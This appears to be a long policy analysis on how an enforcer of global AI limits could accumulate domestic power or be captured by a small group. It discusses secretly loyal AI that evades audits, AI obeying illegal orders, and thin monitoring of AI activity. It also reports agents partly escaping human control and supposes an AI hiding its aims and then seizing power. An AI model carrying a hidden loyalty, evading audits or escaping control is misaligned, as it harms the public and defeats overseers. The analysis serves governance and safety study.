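Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States focus on resilience, regardless of who is ahead or how fast AI advances. The country would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, much as the superpowers stabilised their rivalry by ensuring their nuclear forces could survive a first strike. Burdette and Demelash likewise suggest dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no single strike could stop a country's progress.

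Keeping AI chips in monitored facilities, as MIRI's draft agreement proposes, would make cheating harder, but a register of those facilities would also give any attacker a list of targets. A government that distrusted the enforcer might hide some chips solely to keep its whole AI industry from being destroyed in one night. If the enforcer found the hidden chips, it could take them as proof of a forbidden project.

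Stationing inspectors permanently in data centres could reduce this danger. If American and Chinese inspectors worked in each other's data centres, neither government could bomb the other's without killing its own people or withdrawing them first. A sudden withdrawal would give warning of an attack, as it did when the UN pulled its inspectors out of Iraq shortly before the 2003 invasion. A lone enforcer that sent inspectors abroad but admitted none at home would protect its targets' data centres but not its own, leaving its rivals freer to strike first.

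## How policing the world enlarges executive power at home

A government that may have to close or bomb a foreign data centre at short notice needs secrecy, surveillance, emergency powers and leverage over private companies, many of them domestic. Most of the world's compute is in the United States, so an American enforcer would do much of its monitoring at home.

### How foreign enforcement reaches home

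Suppose American officials suspect that a company in Malaysia is training a forbidden model on rented chips. They ask American cloud companies who is renting large amounts of compute, and because the culprit could be using a front company anywhere, they ask about American customers too. Some of the engineers advising the project live in California, so investigators read their messages. Part of the evidence comes from an intercepted call that the officials keep secret, so an engineer who loses a job over it can't find out why. If the model is three weeks from completion, the president uses emergency powers instead of asking Congress for a new law.

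Each step is a reasonable response to the suspicion. But when the Malaysian project ends, the US government still has the customer records, the investigators and the legal opinions that allowed these steps.

Scher and colleagues think that a halt might have to last for decades and that the restrictions on research may eventually widen. Unlike wartime powers, powers to prevent superintelligence would have no obvious time to expire until someone worked out how to build it safely and convinced the government that they had.

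### Why governments keep the powers

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell imagined a world in which the constant threat of war moved power from businessmen to "specialists on violence", soldiers who had also learned to manage industry and public opinion. Because bombers had put civilians in as much danger as troops, these rulers could demand military discipline from everyone. They would replace elections, which might remove them, with plebiscites to display their support. Lasswell meant this as a possible future that people could still avoid.

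In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs explained how a government's power could grow without anyone planning it. He argued that American government grew in jumps during wars and depressions, then shrank afterwards, but never all the way back. Agencies created in a crisis and the businesses that profit from them lobby to keep the new powers, and people get used to rules they once objected to. About 4 million Americans paid income tax in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945. Employers still deduct it from wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943 to pay for the war.

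Government spending fits this ratchet less well. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but fell to about 11% by 1948. Higgs cared more about a government's powers than its spending. That makes his theory harder to test but more relevant to AI limits, which would take a great deal of authority and comparatively little money.

The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue in *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018) that a government tests methods of control more freely on foreigners, who can't vote it out and can rarely sue it. People who learn these methods abroad later take jobs in domestic agencies and change how those agencies work. They may also bring equipment that the foreign operation has already paid for.

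One case is surveillance in the Philippines, which the historian Alfred McCoy documented in *Policing America's Empire* (2009). The United States took the islands from Spain in 1898 and then fought Filipinos who wanted independence. In 1901 an army captain, Ralph Van Deman, took over an intelligence office in Manila that kept cards on influential Filipinos, with notes on their appearance, finances, relatives and loyalties. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, Van Deman set up a similar service in Washington. It soon had well over a thousand staff and worked with about 250,000 volunteers, who spied on German Americans, socialists and trade unionists. In retirement he kept private files on suspected subversives and shared them with the army and the FBI.

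Van Deman clearly brought his methods home, but the army might have spied on dissenters in 1917 without him. Tsarist Russia, for example, built a large political police force without an overseas empire to learn from. Coyne and Hall also concentrate on methods that returned, but some never did. In the early 1960s, American advisers helped South Vietnam move villagers into guarded "strategic hamlets", which no American government has tried at home. The theory is better at explaining how a method can return than at predicting which methods will. Monitoring of AI chips wouldn't have to return from abroad, since so many of the chips are already in the United States.

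### Nuclear secrecy and the president's authority

Nuclear weapons are the best American precedent, because the government tried to keep a technology from the rest of the world and had to control its own citizens to do it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all the country's fissionable material and put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of it. The Act is also the source of the "born secret" rule, which MIRI cites as a precedent. Under this rule, information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power was secret unless the Commission released it. A physicist working alone at home could in principle create an atomic secret and then commit a crime by telling a colleague. Violators could face the death penalty if they meant to harm the United States.

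The courts have hardly tested this rule. In 1979 the government asked a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed much the same information. No higher court decided whether the rule violates freedom of the press. The research bans in MIRI's draft would raise that issue far more often, because many more people write machine-learning code than design bombs.

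The US president can order a nuclear attack, even a first strike, without anyone else's consent. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman told the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission, and a 1948 policy paper left the decision with the president. This served partly to keep generals from deciding to use the bomb. Later, Soviet missiles could arrive within half an hour, too soon for Congress to meet, which gave another reason to leave the decision with the president. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order, but when a senator asked what would happen then, he said he didn't know exactly.

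That was the first congressional hearing on the subject in more than forty years. Bills to require a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike have never passed, and federal judges have usually declined to rule on whether a president needs Congress's permission to fight. Congress once had more influence over nuclear policy through a joint committee of both houses, which the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors had to keep fully informed for three decades. The committee's members often used that influence to press for more weapons, so a powerful committee doesn't necessarily restrain a programme.

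A president who claimed sole authority over AI enforcement because of the need for speed would have a weaker excuse than Truman's successors had. A thousand H100 chips running at half their rated speed would take about 23 days to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors who discovered the run halfway through would have more than a week to convince a judge. Ten thousand chips could finish in just over two days, but a cluster that size is much harder to hide before it starts. In an emergency, American law already lets agencies begin some intelligence surveillance before a court approves it, if they apply to a special court within seven days.

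### Why no garrison state appeared

The United States spent more than forty years preparing for war with the Soviet Union without becoming the garrison state Lasswell had imagined. Aaron Friedberg, in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), credits institutions that divide power and an old American distrust of strong government. Congress rejected universal military training, resisted higher taxes and blocked plans to direct industry. The armed forces bought most of their weapons from private firms rather than government arsenals. Military spending fell from about 14% of national output in 1953 to about 5% in the late 1970s, and conscription ended in 1973. Friedberg thinks this restraint helped the United States win, because the Soviet state met no such resistance and exhausted its economy.

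This is strong evidence against any claim that a long rivalry must produce a garrison state. But Americans were most successful at resisting expensive powers. The country could manage with a smaller army partly because it relied on nuclear weapons, which needed fewer people and gave the president more personal authority. Enforcing AI limits would also be cheap by military standards, especially once AI can replace some soldiers and officials. Without a tax or a draft to alert them, few voters would notice an agency copying a cloud company's customer records.

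Secret powers can grow for a long time before anyone resists them. A Senate committee under Frank Church, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters, and that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to drive him to suicide. Three telegraph companies had also given the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of international telegrams for thirty years, starting in August 1945. That programme, called SHAMROCK, began as a continuation of wartime censorship. Its stated purpose was foreign intelligence, and no law required the companies to take part.

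Congress responded by setting up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, by requiring a special court's approval for much of the spying inside the United States. Higgs's ratchet can therefore be reversed. Executive power grew again after 11 September 2001, when President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls without that court's warrants. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2005, but in 2008 Congress legalised much of it and shielded the telephone companies from lawsuits. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about a different programme, the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, and Congress ended it in 2015. American institutions did correct abuses, but usually years late and often because someone had leaked them.

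### The "voluntary" framework of 2026

The United States doesn't enforce global AI limits, but in 2026 its government gained considerable influence over who could use the best American models. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It lets the NSA director use a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. The order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

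CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took that at face value and concluded that the administration still had little interest in regulation. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath argued that a voluntary scheme could give the White House more freedom than a compulsory one. Courts would quickly have blocked a permit system that no law authorized, but a company that agrees to a review has little to challenge. Heath also noted that the order never defines a trusted partner or specifies when the partners' privileged access ends. A model could remain restricted to the chosen partners indefinitely, which might suit large developers that wanted to keep out smaller competitors.

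Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two best models, and Americans lost access too. This is a very clear example of what Coyne and Hall describe, because export controls are meant to restrict only foreigners' access.

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and quoted a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was approving access "customer by customer". According to Hiru News, the memo also said this was "not our preferred long-term model". Reports on 8 July said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light"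 for a broad launch.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. This is an inference, because OpenAI may also have shared the government's security concerns or wanted its goodwill. No company is known to have refused a request and released its model anyway. Still, critics on both left and right have called the scheme disguised licensing. The Center is a liberal think tank, while Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same charge on 26 June. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

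The government finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies three days later and had no plans to tell anyone else. People briefed on the meetings told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. During the review, developers would have to limit their own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs.

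In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to its text and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one analyst's view. The last question matters for global limits, because an ally can't check an American model if the developer isn't allowed to share it.

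Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's contents, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus thought they revealed very little (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reed reports that the White House cyber office withheld all thirty of its records, partly on national security grounds (2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*).

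### The case for the framework

The government's main justification is cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws quickly can help criminals break into a hospital's or bank's computer systems, and early access gives officials and the companies that run those systems time to fix the flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agrees that a review before release could catch dangers earlier, but warns of gaps if developers decline to take part. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate, and that presidents may need temporary power to restrict models.

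There are also good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to hide the ability officials were looking for. But this doesn't justify concealing the government's legal authority, the companies involved or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

Those rules matter because early access is valuable. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one party's campaign access to the newest model before an election and denying it to the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about later administrations, which would inherit any choke point this one built.

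The choice of rule affects how much discretion officials have. If the rule is 10^24 FLOP, a company can show that officials let a rival exceed it. Favouritism is much harder to prove when the rule is the NSA director's judgement. Developers can get around a compute threshold, as Tech Policy Press points out, and a secret test of abilities may catch dangerous models that a threshold would miss. But an enforcer that adopted secret tests to catch foreign cheats would also make favouritism at home easier.

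The executive still faces some resistance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which the framework reportedly does not cover. In October, two Democratic senators were demanding answers about industry's influence on the framework (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). But these checks are slow. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 widely less than two weeks after its limited release, long before any of them could have affected the launch.

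### If China were the enforcer

China's government already has much of the domestic control that enforcing AI limits abroad might give an American president. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that every public-facing generative AI service must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. More than 700 large models had registered by the end of 2025. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist a company, and the state holds "golden shares", small stakes with special rights, in leading AI firms. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. The Communist Party has branches inside many private companies and authority over the courts, so a company that lost a dispute with the leadership would have no independent body to appeal to.

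Coyne and Hall's theory would therefore predict a smaller change in China, because its government can try new methods on its own people without first practising on foreigners. It built an enormous system of checkpoints, cameras and phone searches to control Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Chinese companies have sold surveillance equipment to many other governments. If China enforced global AI limits, it would be more likely to export its domestic methods than to bring home methods developed abroad.

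Global enforcement would still add to the party's power. Chinese researchers who fall out with the party can currently move to a laboratory in Singapore or California, but inspectors with access to those laboratories' staff records could track them there. A worldwide register of chips and approved research would leave them fewer places to go.

China is more open in one respect, since it publishes its rules on registering AI services while the American framework remains secret. But Protect Democracy could sue the White House and get 132 pages. China has no opposition party to run an inquiry like the Church Committee's and no free press to publish a leak, so any new powers its leaders gained from policing AI would be much harder to take back.

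## How a small group could capture the enforcing state

Anyone who took over the government that polices AI would also take over its chip registers, its inspectors and whatever AI it had kept for itself. At present a takeover needs the help of thousands of people, many of whom might refuse, but capable AI could do much of their work.

### People who can refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Protesters obstructed the troops, and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators from the building. Within three hours, 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, attributed the quick vote partly to soldiers and police carrying out their duties half-heartedly.

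Officials can refuse too. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored him, the central bank wouldn't give him money and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days.

Rulers also need people to pay for the state. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years but had to recall it in 1640 because he couldn't afford a war against the Scots. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that healthy, contented people work more productively and pay more tax, so even a selfish government has a reason to look after them. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, that reason would weaken, much as it has in some countries that rely on oil revenue.

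A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer helpers. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 200 people, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it. It then has less than a 2% chance of staying secret. If it needed only five such people, the chance would be about 90%.

These checks often fail. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out. Mature democracies have rarely had even an attempted coup, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could change this once it surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They describe three ways this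 might happen.

### AI that openly obeys a leader

A government might start automating its army or civil service for ordinary reasons, such as keeping up with a rival. The head of state then argues that the machines should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. Their designers, rushed by a crisis, train them to obey both him and the law without deciding which takes priority. When he later gives an illegal order, the machines carry it out.

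A small group could seize power this way only if AI can fully do the jobs of soldiers or officials and the government has deployed it widely enough. AI needn't replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough to seize power before.

The plan's weakness is that much of it happens in public, so legislators, judges and officers could insist beforehand that the machines refuse illegal orders. Forethought expects a good deal of pressure for this. It is harder to decide what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. A machine that sides with the president could help him stage a coup, and one that always defers to the judges could help them do the same. Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in military decisions, but this doesn't help if the human involved is the one seizing power.

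### AI with a hidden loyalty

Someone who controls how an AI is built could also make it serve him while it appears to serve everyone else. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI projects. Once AI does most of the research, a project head could tell it to give the next model a secret loyalty to him, without involving any human colleague. That model could pass the loyalty to its successors, and the army might eventually buy a system that one of them had designed.

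This requires AI that can do AI research with little human help, which is getting closer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction of research and made the biggest decisions, such as whether to release a model.

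A secret loyalty also works only if the buyer doesn't find it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have already trained test models to have hidden loyalties that evade audits based only on a model's answers. It also reports that researchers found a model in public use that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. Pistillo and colleagues add that standard tests recently failed to distinguish commercial models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

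A hidden loyalty could still fail or be discovered. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains that training is imprecise, so the model might learn something broader than intended and reveal the loyalty, or later training might erase it. Models from other companies probably wouldn't share the loyalty and could flag suspicious work. Investigators would also have a fairly short list of suspects, with perhaps 25 people at the top, and might need to catch each of them only once. But according to the same essay, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no equally capable model to check the work of that company's model.

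### Exclusive access to the best AI

A would-be ruler might be able to seize power without robot soldiers or secretly loyal AI if only he and a few colleagues could use the best models. Companies already use new models internally before they release them. As models become more dangerous, security rules could restrict access to fewer people, while a chief executive or president demands unrestricted use for himself. Automation would then replace many of the researchers who knew what the models could do. The few people left could use the models to develop weapons, break into military systems, or weaken their opponents one at a time through legal loopholes and propaganda. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that hacking is especially attractive against an automated army, because the attacker can take control of it instead of just disabling it.

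All this depends on the group's AI staying far ahead of everyone else's. If courts, journalists and opposition parties had AI that was nearly as good, they could see what was happening and respond. Even a large lead might matter less than it seems, because nobody knows how much more persuasive than a skilled human campaigner an AI can become.

Access to frontier AI narrowed in 2026, though not to a handful of people. Mythos 5 and the first release of GPT-5.6 went to selected outside organisations, and GPT-5.6 soon reached the public. Systems that the companies have built but not released are harder to know about. Pistillo and colleagues write that the most capable systems run inside the companies, whose disclosures about what those systems do are voluntary, sporadic and based on the companies' own measures.

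### What worldwide enforcement adds

Forethought fears that a leading AI project could protect its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or even sabotaging them. An enforcer of AI limits would do versions of all three as part of its official duties.

If the enforcer closed rival laboratories and kept one of its own, no comparable model would remain to check that laboratory's work. Auditors might have to rely on the laboratory's own AI, which could share the hidden loyalty they were looking for. The army and the ministries would depend on a single supplier, so one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect them all. With no competitors to take its customers, the laboratory would also have less reason to let anyone else use its best models.

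American law may already allow something close to this. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of supplies and services essential to national defence. A president could in theory use it to direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether he could do so without Congress or the courts.

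Enforcement also gives the government a permanent reason for secrecy and force. A president can limit who has access by saying that a leak would help violators, and can justify taking direct command of automated weapons by saying that a hidden laboratory might be days from success. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that whoever controlled a superintelligence could stage a "snap coup" against any political or military authority. If the enforcers controlled one, they would be better equipped than anyone else to overthrow their own government.

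### An invented case

Suppose a democracy called Arden enforces a worldwide cap on training. In the first year, its government closes four of the country's five frontier laboratories and turns the fifth into a state agency. The agency takes over the closed laboratories' chips and is allowed to exceed the cap to catch violators. About 2,000 people can use its best model.

In the second year the model finds a hidden cluster abroad, and the agency disables it remotely. A newspaper learns how the agency did this, so the government restricts access to the model to 40 people, all chosen by the president. Judges and opposition legislators can no longer find out what the model can do.

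In the third year, the agency's systems take over guarding public buildings in the capital and most of the work of the tax and interior ministries. The systems must obey the law, but they must accept the president's interpretation of it on questions of AI security. The opposition objects, and the government replies that the details are secret.

In the fourth year the president loses an election by two percentage points. He says that a foreign AI rigged the count but that he can't publish the evidence. The supreme court finds no sign of rigging and orders him to leave office. He calls the ruling a threat to AI security and ignores it. Thousands of officials resign, but the agency's systems keep collecting taxes and paying the police. Army commanders hesitate because forged messages have convinced each of them that the others support the president. The automated guards at the parliament building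 admit only his allies.

This president didn't need a hidden loyalty, and he may have decided to stay in power only after he lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that one must also explain why the available means of correction fail. In Arden they fail mainly because of what happened in the first two years. If one other laboratory had stayed open, or if the court had kept its own access to the model, experts there could have tested the claim of foreign rigging and exposed the forged messages. The least realistic step is the handover of guards and ministries to AI in the third year. No government has done this on that scale, and it would probably take long enough for many people to object.

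### The Manhattan Trap argument

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, find the same danger in the plan for the United States to reach superintelligence before China. Supporters of that plan assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over even nuclear-armed states. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, the company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of the United States. A coup would become far more likely, and the survival of American democracy, which the plan is meant to protect, would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

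They add that a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Working out how to build one that does this would take time and public debate, which a race doesn't allow. If nothing could limit a superintelligence, they think the best case might be "enlightened despotism".

Katzke and Futerman deliberately make their argument conditional on superintelligence giving a decisive military advantage. Without that advantage, there would be less danger at home but also less reason to race. Still, power over foreign armies doesn't always bring power at home. An American president can order a nuclear attack on any country, but he can't use the bomb to win an election or break a strike. Their conclusion therefore holds only if the superintelligence could also watch opponents, persuade voters and replace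 officials who resigned. Forethought describes roughly that kind of AI.

An enforcer that exempted itself from the limits would win the AI race by barring everyone else from competing. It would be safer than the racing state Katzke and Futerman describe in one respect, because without a close competitor it could take time to build safeguards. Whether it did would depend on the people in charge of it.

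### Safeguards inside a single project

Forethought advises against a single national project unless other dangers make one necessary. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on that but assumes the government might create one anyway. Both suggest ways to make such a project safer, but the main ones are largely untested.

| Safeguard | How it would work | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Split authority | A board approves major steps, and no single person commands enough armed AI for a coup | Whether a board could refuse a determined president |
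| Audits for hidden loyalties | Independent experts examine the model, its training data and its code | Whether they would find a loyalty hidden by a more advanced developer |
| Access for the legislature and courts | Legislators from all major parties can use or monitor the best models, and courts oversee the project | Whether they would understand enough, soon enough, to object |
| Logged use | The project records what everyone asks of its AI, including its leaders, and several people review the records | Whether leaders would accept this, and whether reviewers could keep up |
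| Several suppliers | The army and ministries use AI from independent developers | Whether one developer's model would reliably expose another's |

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal power over the project. A supermajority would have to approve each new model before and after its main training, before any internal use, and whenever it gained new permissions. Any technician could stop a training run immediately, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. The federal office that protects whistleblowers has called legal protection for people who use such dissent channels "untested".

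Some of these ideas have worked elsewhere. The American nuclear regulator lets staff formally challenge safety decisions, and Toyota lets any production-line worker stop the line. But those systems deal with accidents, which managers usually want to prevent. A safeguard against a coup has to work when the people at the top are the danger. The American military's rule that two people must handle a nuclear weapon protects against a rogue officer, but not against a president, who can order its use alone.

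Audits for hidden loyalties are at an early stage. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists testing how well existing defences work against them as research still to be done. Logging looks more manageable, at least if reviewers focus on people's instructions to the AI. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time in August 2026, far too many for people to follow, but the instructions from a project's few leaders would be much less to read.

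Using several suppliers conflicts with closing every laboratory but one. Forethought suggests a compromise in which one project trains the models and several organisations sell access to them. This would make it harder for a few officials to keep the best AI to themselves, but it wouldn't protect against hidden loyalties in the models, because all the organisations would be selling access to the same ones.

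A leader with enough power could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this, but they expect many potential coup leaders to be opportunists who would act only if seizing power were easy. They also point out that a private supplier's terms of service could forbid the use of AI in a coup, and that a government can't rewrite those terms on its own. A state project would have no such supplier. 80,000 Hours warns more generally that stricter government oversight may make it harder for company executives to seize power and easier for officials.

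### Whether such a coup is plausible

AI may never become capable enough to help a small group capture the enforcing state. 80,000 Hours says that there may be a low ceiling on abilities such as persuasion, and that automated research may not produce a runaway lead. Programming already shows little sign of a low ceiling, since Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems by November 2026. But skill at programming is weak evidence of skill at soldiering or political strategy.

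A plotter would also have to trust his AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that in 2026 every leading AI company had at least one incident in which AI agents working inside it partly escaped human control. Someone who knew this might fear that his AI would turn on him halfway through a coup. That should deter cautious plotters, but a reckless one might go ahead, and an AI that hid its aims well could reassure him. Forethought thinks such a coup might succeed until the AI took power from the person who staged it.

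Another objection, that too many people have capable AI for anyone to monopolise it, is much weaker in a world with an exempt enforcer. It described late 2026 well, when several American companies were competing and Chinese developers were publishing models only months behind theirs, but the enforcer's job would include closing those companies and stopping those releases.

The strongest objection is that a strict ban would apply to the enforcer too. If training above MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP were banned for everyone, nobody could legally build the superhuman systems that all three routes to a coup depend on. This ban would do more to prevent an AI-enabled coup than any board or audit inside an exempt project.

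Limits on frontier AI would still leave governments with the models they already had. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that many governments have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. Even AI no better than the models of 2026 might let a leader investigate every opponent's taxes or search every critic's messages for evidence of a crime. Elected leaders have gradually dismantled democracies this way without AI.

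A group that captured the enforcing state by ordinary means could also end the ban. It would control the country's monitored chips, and the domestic inspectors who should report a forbidden training run would work for it. A large cluster could pass MIRI's ceiling within days. Building something far more capable than existing models would take much longer, which would give foreign inspectors time to notice, if the enforcer had admitted any.

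## What could bind the enforcer

Nobody can make a hegemon admit inspectors, so any limits on it would have to be voluntary. Strong states have sometimes accepted such limits, usually because they wanted something they could not get by force.

### Why a strong state might tie its own hands

Ikenberry (2001), in *After Victory*, studied what states do with the sudden power they gain by winning a major war. The winner can dominate the other states, withdraw, or build institutions that limit everyone, itself included. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. If the winner accepts some limits, weaker states have more reason to join an order that favours it, and the winner doesn't have to keep coercing them. It gives up some gains now in return for an arrangement that may outlast its lead.

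Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. At the height of its power, it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions and NATO. Ikenberry concedes that it tried to lock other states in while staying as free as possible itself, but he thinks the institutions still restrained it. He says such an order limits the "returns to power". A party that loses an election in a working democracy can accept defeat because it loses office for only a few years and can stand again. Frontier AI could increase those returns, because a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage might never have to risk losing again.

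In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised much of Ikenberry's book but doubted that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) effectively limit a hegemon. The WTO's history gives both some support. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The WTO ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, the European Union prepared to tax about $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December, more than a year early. Later, American officials decided that the WTO's appeal judges were exceeding their powers. The United States remained a member but blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges were left to hear any appeal, including those in cases against the United States.

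Bush lifted the steel tariffs because the European Union could hurt American exporters. A ruling against a country enforcing AI limits would likewise be effective only if someone could act on it. Ikenberry also argues that institutions bind democracies to one another more firmly than they bind other states, so his theory offers less hope for a pact that includes China.

### Mutual restraint

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody can stop an attacker, and under hierarchy, where nobody can stop the ruler. His alternative is "negarchy", an order in which several powers restrain one another and none rules the rest. Distance and weak weapons once provided some of that restraint. As technology removes these natural restraints, he says, people have to build their own, eventually on a global scale.

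Deudney's article *The Philadelphian system* (1995) offers the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as an example. The states kept their own governments and militias, while the federal government had a small army and several branches that could block one another. The arrangement lasted more than seventy years, until eleven states seceded and the federal government fought a war to bring them back. In a review of the book, Inoguchi (2008) objected that Deudney doesn't explain how the world could reach such a union without the violence and rigid hierarchy that his theory is meant to avoid.

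Having a single state police frontier AI would create a hierarchy, while having no limits would be closer to anarchy. A middle ground would require other states to be able to stop the enforcer. Five constraints might make that possible.

| Constraint | Danger it addresses | Who could defeat it | Technology it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-enforcement by a rival | One power exempting itself | Both enforcers acting together | Mostly existing inspection and intelligence methods |
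| Equal inspection | Secret training by the enforcer | A government that refuses entry | Reliable records of what chips compute |
| Shared shutdown controls | Seizure of data centres or models | Whoever makes or holds the chips | Tamper-resistant locks on chips |
| Expiry dates | Lock-in | An enforcer that ignores the date | None, though chip licences would help |
| Guaranteed shares of benefits | Lost legitimacy, balancing and war | An enforcer that no longer needs anyone | None, though data centres abroad would help |

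### Co-enforcement and collusion

Under MIRI's draft, where the United States and China run the Executive Council together, Chinese inspectors could block an American training run above the ceiling. China also has large intelligence services and nuclear weapons, so it could probably find out about a secret run and make Washington worry about the consequences.

This check works because an exemption for one power harms the other, but an exemption for both may suit them equally well. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body permit training above the ceiling for activities that its director considers safe, such as safety evaluations. The Council appoints the director and can dismiss him. Washington and Beijing could agree that each needed a few larger models for safety work. Neither would then have a reason to use its veto, and the other members would have no veto. The draft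 also lets the Council amend the treaty for every member. Other members may send the Council recommendations, which it can ignore.

Rivals have cooperated at everyone else's expense before. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let both keep their nuclear weapons.

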